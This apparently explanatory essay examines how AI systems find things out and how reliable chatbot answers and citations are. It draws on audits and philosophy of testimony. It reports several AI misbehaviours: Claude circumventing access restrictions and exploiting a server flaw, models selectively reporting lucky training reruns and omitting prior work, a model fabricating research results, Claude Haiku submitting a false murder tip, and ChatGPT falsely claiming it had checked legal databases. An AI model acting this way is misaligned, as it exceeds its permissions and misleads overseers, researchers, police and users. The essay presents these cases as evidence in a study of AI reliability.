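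Obtaining unpublished records often means asking an official for them. The US Freedom of Information Act gives any "person" the right to request records, and defines "person" in terms of individuals and organisations. An AI agent can draft the request and send reminders, but someone has to make the request in their own name and, if the agency refuses, decide whether to sue. Other records are online but behind a login or a payment page. Marchal and colleagues say that models have only a limited ability to retrieve information from proprietary or specialised systems.

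Some limits on what AI systems can find out are matters of permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and in other cases using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. A reporter who did these things might get a story but might also break the law. When an agent gathering records cannot get a document, it should report that and let a person decide whether to try another way.

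Once the data are available, agents are often very useful. The reporter who built the database of California schools in earthquake zones had to reconcile misspelled names from several official sources. An agent could do much of that work and list the doubtful matches for a person to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns against generalising from this sort of success. Many evaluations have found that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but in a lot of research work it is not.

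Someone also has to judge what is worth finding out. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. The two best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, none of six models met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Planning research differs from news judgement, so these results are only indirect evidence about how well a model would choose stories.

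### The seeds of the elliptic curves

In October 2026, Claude solved a puzzle in the history of cryptography that people had failed to solve for years. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet. Each curve came from a 20-byte "seed". A hash function scrambles the seed, and the result fixes part of the curve's equation.

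The scrambling prevents anyone from picking a particular curve directly, but someone who knew of a secret weakness could try seeds until one produced a weak curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, which made some people suspicious.

The best available account of where the seeds came from was testimony. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, supposedly made them from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the exact words. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that two NSA engineers generated the seeds and that, years later, nobody could remember how.

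Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started with the computer's clock time.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a program to test it. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains the procedure:

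1. Start the generator with a particular date and time, to the second.
2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each string as a candidate seed.
3. Reject the candidates that do not give a valid curve.
4. Compare the rest with the published seeds.

If the clock is set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed for the P-256 curve. A search over two years, or about 63 million seconds, with 8,000 candidates per second covers about 5 × 10¹¹ strings. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte strings, so the probability that a wrong method would hit a particular one of the ten published seeds on Valsorda's list by luck is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

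Anyone who can run a short program can compare its output with a document printed in 2000, so nobody needs to take Claude's or Anthropic's word for the answer. The story about Solinas gave the right year, 1997, but the wrong method, even though it supposedly came from someone who had been there.

The answer doesn't explain why the standards contain only ten of the 21 seeds that the procedure in Valsorda's list accepts. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug in the original software, and found none that fitted well. Even so, a deliberate backdoor now looks very unlikely. The technique critics had described would need a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Someone free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had only about 2³⁰ options, roughly a trillion times fewer.

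### The Riemann hypothesis

A month later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

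- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two separate programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof-checking programs accepted the proof, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

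A computer can do the last three, but the first requires human judgement. A correct proof of the wrong statement would be useless, and no proof checker would detect the mistake.

Two outside mathematicians also published their checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, provides the scripts so anyone can repeat the work. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only to start the checkers and collect their results. Those results didn't depend on Claude's judgment, because a proof checker gives the same result whoever starts it. If Claude Code had misreported the results, other people running the same programs would have found out.

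The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but they don't make it easy to understand why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge released no human-readable paper with the code. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it is unfinished and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis that appeared online the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers of the Lean proof could rely on the checkers instead of having to trust the author or work through the argument, as readers of the draft did.

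Claude made both discoveries by inference, in the sense used for the woman in the café. Nobody had told it the answers, although people chose the problems and Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude also relied on mathematics and documents that people had produced, as any human mathematician or historian would.

### When readers have only the write-up

Most research results are harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training AI. Each model had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers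 had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen it.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only improvements within the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose a new method has the same average score as the old one, and the scores of its runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run has a 50% chance of beating the old method's average. The best of ten runs has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) and will beat it by about 1.5 points on average. A reader who sees only the best score will think the new method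 works.

Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up did not mention reruns. Both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. Human scientists sometimes report only their best results too, but that does not help a reader decide whether to believe the models.

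GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got a higher score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. The researchers worked out where the method came from because the model had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Without that clue, a reader might have mistaken recall from training for an original discovery.

Some models have gone further and made results up. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The fact-checkers at Der Spiegel faced a similar problem with Relotius, because they couldn't see for themselves what his articles described. An AI experiment at least leaves computer logs, but these help only if someone keeps them outside the model's control and someone reads them.

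In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the test, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

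A detective who received the tip would reasonably have taken it as testimony from someone who knew something, but there was no witness and no evidence. The detective could have asked how the sender knew, but finding out that the tip had no basis would have taken time away from real leads. The case also bears on judgement, because the model had been left to choose what to do with the page and chose to send a murder tip. We cannot infer how often this happens from one incident with a small model.

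### Which part of the premise survives

AI systems can now find things out for themselves by taking readings, asking questions, running experiments and proving theorems. They still depend heavily on people for facts that come from being in a place, winning someone's confidence or having the standing to demand a record. Much of the most valuable journalism consists of facts like these, so a chatbot answering a question about yesterday's council meeting is nearly always repeating someone else's work.

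When a system finds something out for itself, readers may still have to take its word for it. How much this matters depends on how hard the finding is to check. One program needed less than half an hour to check a proof for a famous problem in mathematics, while repeating one model's work in Epoch's experiment could take up to 3,000 hours of chip time. An interview may be impossible to repeat, because the person may refuse to talk again or say something different the second time.

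## How often are AI answers and their citations right?

A chatbot with no direct access to a council meeting can still be a good source on it if it repeats the local paper accurately. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and academics have tested how well AI products do this by asking several of them the same questions and grading the answers. In 2026 the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions on the day's news. But a study of Google's AI summaries on health estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them. Much of the difference comes from which questions were asked and how the answers were graded.

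### Wrong on some days, right on others

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes from a British fact-checking charity that put 22 questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
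- **Transparency:** whether the answer admits uncertainty, names good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when it may not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the same question gets materially the same answer over time and in different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

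Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive questions. But some models gave outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as if it were current. Several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the country, which can easily mislead people. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Wales but not for most working-age adults in England.

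In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. A one-day test can easily miss this kind of fault. If a model answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Asking again on another day can expose an unstable answer, but it won't expose an answer that is consistently out of date.

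The Open Data Institute compared models' answers about public services with the government's own website and reported that every model's results varied widely. Giving models examples to follow is a common way to improve answers, but here it made them shorter and less accurate.

### Questions built on propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a harder test. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

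An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these failed, and the rest were "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That leaves about 33 muddled answers.

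In one of the unsuccessful answers, Meta AI said a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was lenient, because a page could pass even if a reader had to get through several false articles to reach an accurate one. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have done worse on Russian stories. The test had only 30 questions, so the size of the chatbots' lead is uncertain.

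AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing mostly did not. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools make more errors when unreliable sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims even after it had published articles correcting it.

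### The day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on events that the BBC had usually reported within the previous day. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they generated 25 multiple-choice questions from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The 2,100 questions covered details such as names, dates and figures.

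Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Grok 4 scored 95.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its small lead means little. The multiple-choice format helped all the models. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% with five answer options to about 70% without them.

All six models did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model relied on English-language sources that gave 10–12%. More than 70% of all errors came from failing to find a relevant source or finding one with different details, while only 3% came from misreading the right source. Readers may find the more common errors hard to notice, because the answer can match a real source.

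The researchers also altered a detail in some of the English questions. One BBC story said that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead, so the right answer was that there was not enough information. Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 46% of the time. Detecting a false premise still helps, as long as the chatbot tells the user about it.

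*Introducing NewsBench*, by the company Forum AI, ranks the chatbots very differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news, and that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error.

| Chatbot | Correct answers, Suzgun and colleagues | Answers with no factual error, Forum AI |
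|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 57% |
| Gemini | 94% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 75% |
| Claude | 90% | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 85% (GPT-5) | 91% |

Between the two columns, ChatGPT goes from last to first and Grok from first to last. The tests used different questions, and the companies may have updated their products between them. The difference in scoring may matter even more. Suzgun and colleagues graded one fact per question, whereas Forum AI looked for any error in the whole answer, which penalises long answers. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five statements has about a 90% chance of containing no error, but one with 25 statements has about a 60% chance.

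### Two measures of citation support

An answer can be right even if its citations don't support it. Researchers usually measure support in two ways, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to a 2023 benchmark called ALCE. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's factual statements that their cited sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they accompany.

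Suppose a chatbot makes four statements about the bridge and gives five citations, labelled A to E.

| Statement | Citations | What the pages say |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed at 7 a.m. | A, B | A confirms it, but B covers only the bridge's history |
| Gusts reached 60 mph | C, D | Both confirm it |
| Buses are using the old road | E | E says that the buses are cancelled |
| The bridge will reopen on Thursday | None | |

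The sources fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. Leaving out the statement with no citation raises the share of supported statements to two out of three, or 67%. All three figures describe the same answer, so a figure for "citation accuracy" means little unless the report explains what the researchers counted.

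A system can raise its precision by citing only its safest statements, so recall matters too. Graders also differ in strictness. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs graders to give a recall score of zero to a claim that needs a citation but has none, but to accept a citation as relevant even if it supports only some of the statement's key points.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. The bridge may really reopen on Thursday, and page A may have the wrong closing time.

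### How well the citations hold up

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They used an automatic classifier to compare each cited statement with the pages cited for it. One Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages contained that advice.

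The classifier found support for 47% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human graders, so the researchers corrected for its mistakes and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as recall does, would reduce the estimated share to about 40%.

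Agnoli and colleagues also had an AI model grade the Overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should include or avoid. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but 22% for completeness. They nearly always recommended care with the right urgency in emergencies. But for 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim.

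An Overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its citations supported its claims. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, perhaps because the model did not always take its answers from the pages it cited. Readers therefore could not have used the presence of citations to pick out the better answers.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a much better result. The cited pages did not support 11% of the 98,020 claims collected in March and April. For 4% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed, and for 7%, no cited page addressed the claim.

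Several differences help explain the gap between the two studies. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, while the other study's health questions averaged 44 words and often needed detailed answers. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, even if Google had cited that page for a different statement. That test is easier to pass and less useful to a reader who follows the link beside a sentence. The studies also used different AI graders.

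Human reporters can misstate their sources too. Every Overview in this study had citations, but the cited pages did not address most of the unsupported claims. NPR incorrectly wrote that most of those claims lacked citations.

The two studies also differ on whether Overviews use better sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues gave the cited websites an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues graded individual pages on six criteria for health websites, and ordinary results did slightly better on four. Google has long applied especially strict standards when ranking health pages, so Overviews could use better sources than ordinary search on general topics but worse ones on health.

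AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis of 4,326 searches that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%.

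Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have done better on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports how often the cited page supported the claim, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These precision figures exclude claims with no citation. The same paper reports that STORM, an academic system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, scored about 85% on both measures. Its errors were mostly inaccurate paraphrases and unsupported inferences, and it rarely invented a source.

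An AI answer can have good citations and still reach a bad conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research contradicted the relevant review on at least one fact in 55% of its conclusions.

### Earlier audits

The largest international test of chatbots on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) organised with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had invented details or outdated information. One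 assistant named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, according to DW.

The BBC had run a smaller test earlier that year. The EBU reports that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

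In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within its first three results. They gave the tools each excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than free versions did. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites.

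In one series of tests, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots declined many news questions in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025. This may explain part of the increase, since a chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a falsehood.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

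Most of these audits used questions that the auditors expected to be difficult or important. Google told NPR that the propaganda questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That is probably true, so the failure rate does not measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. But people who have just seen a false story may well ask about it, so the results still matter to them. Xu and colleagues' trending searches are closer to everyday use, although they do not include private questions, such as those about a rash or a tenancy agreement.

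Several of the graders also had something to gain. Oumi used its own software to check whether sources supported the answers, and Forum AI used its study to promote its own AI judges. The EBU's members are broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences. AI companies also have an interest in disputing the results, and Google said that Oumi's study had "serious holes". These interests make it more important that outsiders can check the figures, but do not show that any of them are wrong. Suzgun, Xu, Agnoli and their colleagues all released their data.

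The results also go out of date quickly. The developers of the main chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested in February have all since released newer models. Companies may also fix the answers to questions that auditors send them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Bing would now score better on the same test, even if it handled other false stories no better than before. Auditors therefore need new questions for each round, or at least some secret ones.

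None of these audits gave the same questions to people under the same conditions. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to, but could not arrange it in time for same-day news. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got such questions right using a search engine. This is his guess, and a proper trial with students would be cheap to run.

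Newspapers provide a rough comparison. Forum AI found errors in about 30% of chatbot answers, while people named in American newspaper stories have found factual errors in about half of those stories. But a news story usually contains more statements than a chatbot's answer, and the people who checked the stories had firsthand knowledge of the events. Suzgun and colleagues treated the BBC's article as correct, so a chatbot that repeated a BBC mistake would have been marked correct.

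A chatbot that relies on newspapers can repeat their errors and add its own. If 3% of a newspaper's statements are wrong and a chatbot misreports 5% of the statements it repeats, about 8% of the chatbot's versions will be wrong (1 − 0.97 × 0.95), assuming its mistakes are independent of the newspaper's and never correct them. A reader who opens the original article avoids the errors the chatbot added, but only if the citation leads to the right page.

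## Does the record justify believing an AI system?

Audits have found fault with about 5% to 45% of chatbots' answers, depending on the questions and the grading. A reader still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Reductionists say the reader should look for positive reasons to trust the source, while anti-reductionists say the reader should believe it unless there is reason for doubt. Both camps had human speakers in mind, but they call for much the same evidence when the source is an AI system.

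### What a track record has to show

Hume thought people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. A user could judge a chatbot the same way by checking a sample of its answers. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make that result less likely, so the user can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

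Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. If a system answers n questions in a row correctly, the highest error rate p that remains plausible is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Answers checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the user would have noticed any error and that the questions were a random sample of the kinds they will keep asking. If 270 of the 300 questions were about geography and 30 were about medicines, the 1% limit holds only for that mixture. For medicines alone, the user has 30 correct answers, which are consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5%.

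The limit also applies only to the version they checked. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. It answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death. In July it gave a better answer, 1502. But an update can also make answers worse, and a record from the old version cannot rule this out.

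Reliability varies by topic partly because models learn best what their training text repeats. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* gives the example of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a philosophical label that appears in only a handful of papers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it said it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a related and much better-known argument, ChatGPT described that argument well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible. Magnus used a 2023 version, but reliability was still uneven in the February 2026 news audit, where all six chatbots did worst in Hindi.

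People often test a source on what they already know and, if it passes, trust it on the rest. Magnus explains that this works with human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's does. A chatbot may become less reliable at just that point, because users tend to know widely repeated facts, which models get right most often.

Hardly anyone will check 300 answers on each topic they care about, so most users have to rely on published audits. Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism allows this, because evidence about a source may come from other people's testimony, though not from the source itself. But Heersmink and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about their training data, which makes it hard to tell which topics a model covers well. Users therefore need an audit that tested questions similar to theirs on a model close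 to the current one, and often no such audit exists.

### Fluent answers and missing cues

Fricker also expects hearers to monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. One such sign is how someone talks about a subject. Magnus borrows a distinction from Harry Collins and Robert Evans between command of a field's language and the ability to contribute to the field. In people the two tend to go together, because people who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics. A language model can write like a physicist about things it gets wrong, so readers can infer very little from its style.

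DuVall notes that a user also cannot read a chatbot's body language or tone of voice. One reason to believe a careful friend is that we remember times when the friend kept quiet because they did not know. Users usually have no such memories of a chatbot.

An AI system's assurances about its answers are no more reliable than the answers. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The cases were fake, and a judge fined two lawyers for citing them. The lawyer would have had some reason to believe a human assistant who claimed to have looked the cases up, because an assistant caught lying about that would probably be fired.

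Readers can still reject answers that are obviously absurd. ChatGPT once gave Magnus an answer in which the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that Popper and Lewis don't match the names in the thesis.

How much this filtering helps depends on how good the reader is at it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, imagines a chatbot whose answers are true 60% of the time and a reader who correctly judges whether an answer is true 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader believes 540 of the 600 true ones and 40 of the 400 false ones, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. If the reader judges correctly only 60% of the time, they believe 360 true answers and 160 false ones, and the figure drops to about 69%. Iizuka leaves open how well people filter AI answers. Magnus's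 argument suggests that they do it worse than usual, because the false answers sound just like the true ones.

DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert, since it can meet eight of eleven criteria for expertise, including a good track record. But it cannot be a credible ordinary testifier, whether one follows Fricker, Lackey or the anti-reductionist Christopher Insole. This seemingly odd result is mostly explained by the different evidence people use in the two cases. They judge experts largely by evidence from outside the conversation, such as exam results and past successes, and a model can have plenty of that. They judge a stranger giving directions by how the stranger behaves, and a chatbot gives them little evidence of that kind.

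### Does the default cover machines?

Anti-reductionists might hope to avoid all this checking. Burge holds that people may accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true, because it appears to come from a rational source or from something that depends on one. Since chatbots' answers are nearly always intelligible, Heersmink and colleagues think Burge's principle gives users some warrant to believe them. They consider this a problem because the answers do not come from a rational source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject the assumption that the answers are intelligible. They hold that words have literal meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, so if models lack those intentions, users strictly have nothing to understand.

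Burge's phrase "depends on one" offers a way around both objections, since a book is not rational but depends on an author who was. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, builds on a later paper by Burge to argue that some instruments can testify, including conversational AIs. Models certainly depend on the people who wrote their training text, but they compose new sentences, whereas a book preserves sentences that somebody presented as true. The new sentences can include claims that presumably no art historian ever made, such as that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815.

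A model that can help prove a difficult theorem has some of the abilities that Burge associates with reason, so it may itself be a rational source. But this does not show that it used those abilities to produce a particular answer, since even a brilliant mathematician sometimes guesses at a date.

Reid's version of the default rests on a match between two human tendencies, to tell the truth and to believe what others say. Training can give a model something like the first, since grading answers against known facts makes true answers more likely. Training on people's ratings also makes answers that people enjoy more likely, which is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) lists sycophancy among the things that bear on whether relying on AI is justified. Our trust developed among human speakers, so there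 is no reason to expect it to match the truthfulness of chatbots.

Even if the default did cover machines, most users know that chatbots make things up, and this knowledge is a defeater. Heersmink and colleagues mention in a footnote that it may cancel the warrant of better-informed users. Someone who had never heard of the problem would then be more justified in believing a chatbot than someone who had. Many philosophers avoid this awkward result by also counting doubts that a person ought to have. By late 2026, with more than a billion people using AI and warnings on many of the products, nearly every adult user ought to have this doubt.

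DuVall suggests a broader defeater. Anyone who considers that a model produces answers by repeatedly choosing a likely next word may always find a reason to doubt them. This goes too far, since the same procedure correctly answered about 95% of the news questions in one audit. The mechanism alone doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Known failures do, and they count most on the topics where they occur. To defeat the resulting doubt, a user needs evidence that the model has a good record on that topic, or a cited page that they have opened and read. This is roughly what the reductionist already required.

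### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

Many philosophers, including Coady, Lackey and Goldberg, hold that machines cannot testify and are at most instruments. Faria calls this the orthodox view. On this view, a belief based on a machine's output is an instrument-based belief, like believing that it is 26 °C because the thermometer reads 26.

Iizuka sets out Ernest Sosa's two conditions for a belief based on an instrument to be justified. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it give good results many times or having been told that it works. Both conditions make sense for chatbots. The first requires reliability only in the situation, so it allows for a model that is reliable on geography but not on medicines. A track record supplies the basis that the second requires.

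Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so Sosa's conditions would leave us with hardly any justified beliefs. Even atomic clocks deviate slightly from the standard second. Iizuka replies that someone who looks at a clock reading 1:55:06 believes only that it is about five to two, and the clock is accurate enough for that. This reply works for clocks but does not apply well to chatbots, because many of their errors are not small. If a user asks who the 39th US president was and the chatbot names someone other than Jimmy Carter, the answer is not even approximately correct.

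Freiman also worries that theories of instruments were made for dials and lights and don't cover the content of a sentence. He therefore proposed a separate category of technology-based beliefs. Iizuka objects that Freiman only sketched the category and did not say when such beliefs are justified. Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while a user who interprets the answer regards the chatbot as an instrument. For example, someone interpreting a confident answer about a diet might conclude only that many websites recommend the diet. Bell would leave the concept of testimony alone and reason about AI systems *as if* they were testifiers, as scientists use a model of something without believing that the two are the same.

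Iizuka's proposal is the most useful of these in practice, because users can choose how to read an answer. But none of the labels makes an answer more likely to be true.

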